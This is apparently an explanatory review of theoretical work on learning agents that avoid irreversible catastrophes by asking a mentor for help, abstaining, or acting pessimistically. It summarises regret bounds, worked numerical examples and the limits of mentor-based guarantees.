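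*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models mistakes that cannot be undone. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. In each round the learner sees a description of its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

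Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus the learner's. The aim is an algorithm whose regret and share of rounds spent asking the mentor both approach zero as the planned run gets longer. The algorithm is given the run's length in advance, so it can be more careful in longer runs.

The learner also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that following the mentor's advice from a similar situation adds a risk of at most

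L × [distance between the two situations]

where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, the old advice adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which a learner asks the mentor falls to zero, any such learner's worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum. In that case, the mentor is certain to survive and the learner almost certainly doesn't.

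The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section provides no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with L equal to 1. The wrong action then has an average risk of 2.5 in 100,000. The learner never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

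With a million sections, the learner would still guess wrong about half the time, but each section would be so narrow that L would keep the risk from each mistake tiny. The learner would have about an 88 percent chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions but far fewer than rounds.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The result changes if the mentor follows a rule that a learner could work out from examples. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. If it brakes at 20 metres, it also brakes at 10, so the learner can infer many other answers from one. In the example with 10,000 sections, an answer about one section gave the learner no information about any other.

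The VC dimension measures this difference. It is the largest number of situations for which the possible rules can produce every combination of answers, which is 1 for the braking rule and at least 10,000 for the sections. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of questions both approach zero if the learner knows a class of rules containing the mentor's, the class has finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places. If the class meets a stricter condition, the situations can come in any order.

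Their algorithm combines a standard learning method with a rule for asking:

1. It gives each candidate rule a weight. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that would have answered differently.
2. In the other rounds, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights, and checks which action the rule recommends.
3. It looks for an earlier situation, similar to the present one, in which the mentor took that same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

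The first two steps limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the third limits how dangerous each can be. If the learner makes 100 mistakes, with L equal to 1 and a set distance of 0.001, they add at most 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over the whole run.

The third step doesn't lead to endless questions, because each answer makes the surrounding situations familiar. But the number of answers needed depends heavily on how many features describe a situation. Halving the set distance takes about twice as many answers with one feature and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

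### When actions change what comes next

A learner usually has other goals besides avoiding catastrophe, and its actions often affect the situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a learner that must also earn rewards, in an environment that may contain traps and never resets. The paper compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start. If the learner falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the comparison therefore includes the reward it loses in every later round.

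An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model provably earns nearly as much as the mentor in this one, without any change. The earlier guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the similarity assumption, so it also covers one in which "catastrophe" means reaching a state the mentor would not have reached. If the total chance of reaching such a state is 3 percent, the learner loses roughly 3 percent of the possible reward by being in worse states.

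The guarantee takes hold very slowly. The share of rounds spent asking is of the order of

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of features. The average reward lost per round shrinks at the same rate. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Share of a million rounds spent asking | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
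| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so the learner doesn't have to cover every kind of situation with its own questions.

### Why a guarantee of optimality leads into traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it is dangerous to guarantee that a learner will eventually find the best behaviour in any environment, though a designer might prefer such a learner to one that needs a mentor. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. This is a weak demand, since an agent that has already fallen into a trap can still meet it.

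The proof considers any plan the agent has tried a finite number of times, say 50. One possible environment is identical to the real one until the agent tries the plan a 51st time, after which it gets the maximum reward forever. The agent's data can't rule this environment out. To be optimal there as well, the agent has to try the plan again, and the same argument then applies to the 52nd time. It must therefore try every plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps arising.

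Some of those plans may be fatal. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 percent, and that chance keeps falling towards zero with further attempts. The agent can escape this only if its destruction becomes impossible, as it would be for a robot locked in an empty padded room. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated.

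The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. It also assumes that the guarantee covers every computable environment, so a designer who can rule out environments where the 51st attempt leads to paradise can avoid the conclusion. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agent will be destroyed.

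An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability may stop exploring, as Rothschild's seller does once another trial is no longer worth its cost. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, even though the agent may never find a better option. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

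### Agents that leave exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers approaches zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

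In simulated tests, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares. About a fifth of the squares held traps, which gave any agent that entered a reward of −30 per step forever, and another fifth held dispensers that usually gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor chose about 7 percent of Mentee's steps.

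Mentee can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own conclusions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that considers the most probable explanations of its data, enough to cover, for example, 95 percent of its belief. The agent chooses the plan with the best result under the least favourable of these explanations. If it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause any given kind of event that has not happened before, although its mentor may.

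The proof works like the one about curiosity. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible environment that is identical to the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward from then on. The agent can't rule out this environment from its data either, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids the event, and its designers don't need to list the disasters they fear. But the agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, such as the first use of a treatment that works.

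The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

Kosoy proves a stronger result for a learner that considers a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states. If the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action at least occasionally, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible, even if the advisor's own average is poor. An advisor who picks at random among ten safe roads is enough, because the learner finds out that all ten are safe and can then work out which is fastest.

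*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) allows for several mentors. Its agent hands control to a mentor when it expects little reward from its own plans, and also follows mentors for long stretches to find out how well they do. It is competitive with the best mentor in all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Over a million steps, the exceptions are about 1 percent, ignoring constants. The long stretches are safe only if no mentor leads the agent into a trap.

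### What the mentor does not know

All these results take the mentor's knowledge as given, but someone had to acquire it. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot learned which cuts are dangerous partly from the mistakes of earlier surgeons. Asking the surgeon spares the robot's patients from the same mistakes, and thousands of robots could use the same answers. But asking can't supply knowledge that nobody has. In the grid experiment, the researchers programmed the locations of the traps into the mentor.

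A guarantee that a learner will do as well as its mentor is also only as good as the mentor. If the mentor runs a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe in each round, a learner that copies it perfectly has no regret after 1,000 rounds but a 63 percent chance of having caused a catastrophe. In 2006, the regulator and the ethics committee had approved the first dose of TGN1412, so a learner that asked them would have given it. Six men ended up in intensive care, but the learner would have had no regret by this measure.

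A cautious mentor causes the opposite problem. Suppose the doctor in the clinic example always gives the old treatment. A learner that copies the doctor has no regret relative to the doctor, but it never finds out whether the new treatment is safe, and 20 fewer patients in every 100 may be cured as a result. Kosoy's stronger guarantee doesn't help, because the doctor never takes the better action.

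Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That is good advice for a delivery robot, because people can keep delivering parcels themselves. It helps less with a new disease that no doctor knows how to treat, because patients face a serious risk whether or not anyone tries something new.

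Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if it would never take those actions itself. This is a reason to ask the mentor what it would do instead of asking it to approve the learner's plans. The disadvantage is that the learner finds out about one acceptable action, but not whether the others are dangerous or merely unfamiliar.

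The learner must also notice when it needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which would normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a learner that compared only sizes would treat the two as alike and not ask. They reply that the learner doesn't need a full description of what makes cases similar, only a way to detect unfamiliar ones. But their proof requires perfect detection, and they acknowledge that building such a detector is still a major open problem.

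### Learning with nobody to ask

In their 2026 conference paper *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the learner either follows an existing policy or abstains, which earns zero and provides no information. Following the policy earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. The learner knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that the policy's reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

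The learner follows the policy only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops following it in any small region where the data show that it does harm. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a million rounds it is about 14, so if the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single trial loses at most about 14 units, which is bad but tolerable over a run of that length. Regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as long as situations keep arising with the same probabilities.

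Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary but not always enough. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always tries the policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because any trial might be ruinous and abstaining never reveals whether the policy would have worked. Their model contains no true traps, since a long enough run can make up for any single loss. They leave the case of traps without a mentor to future work.
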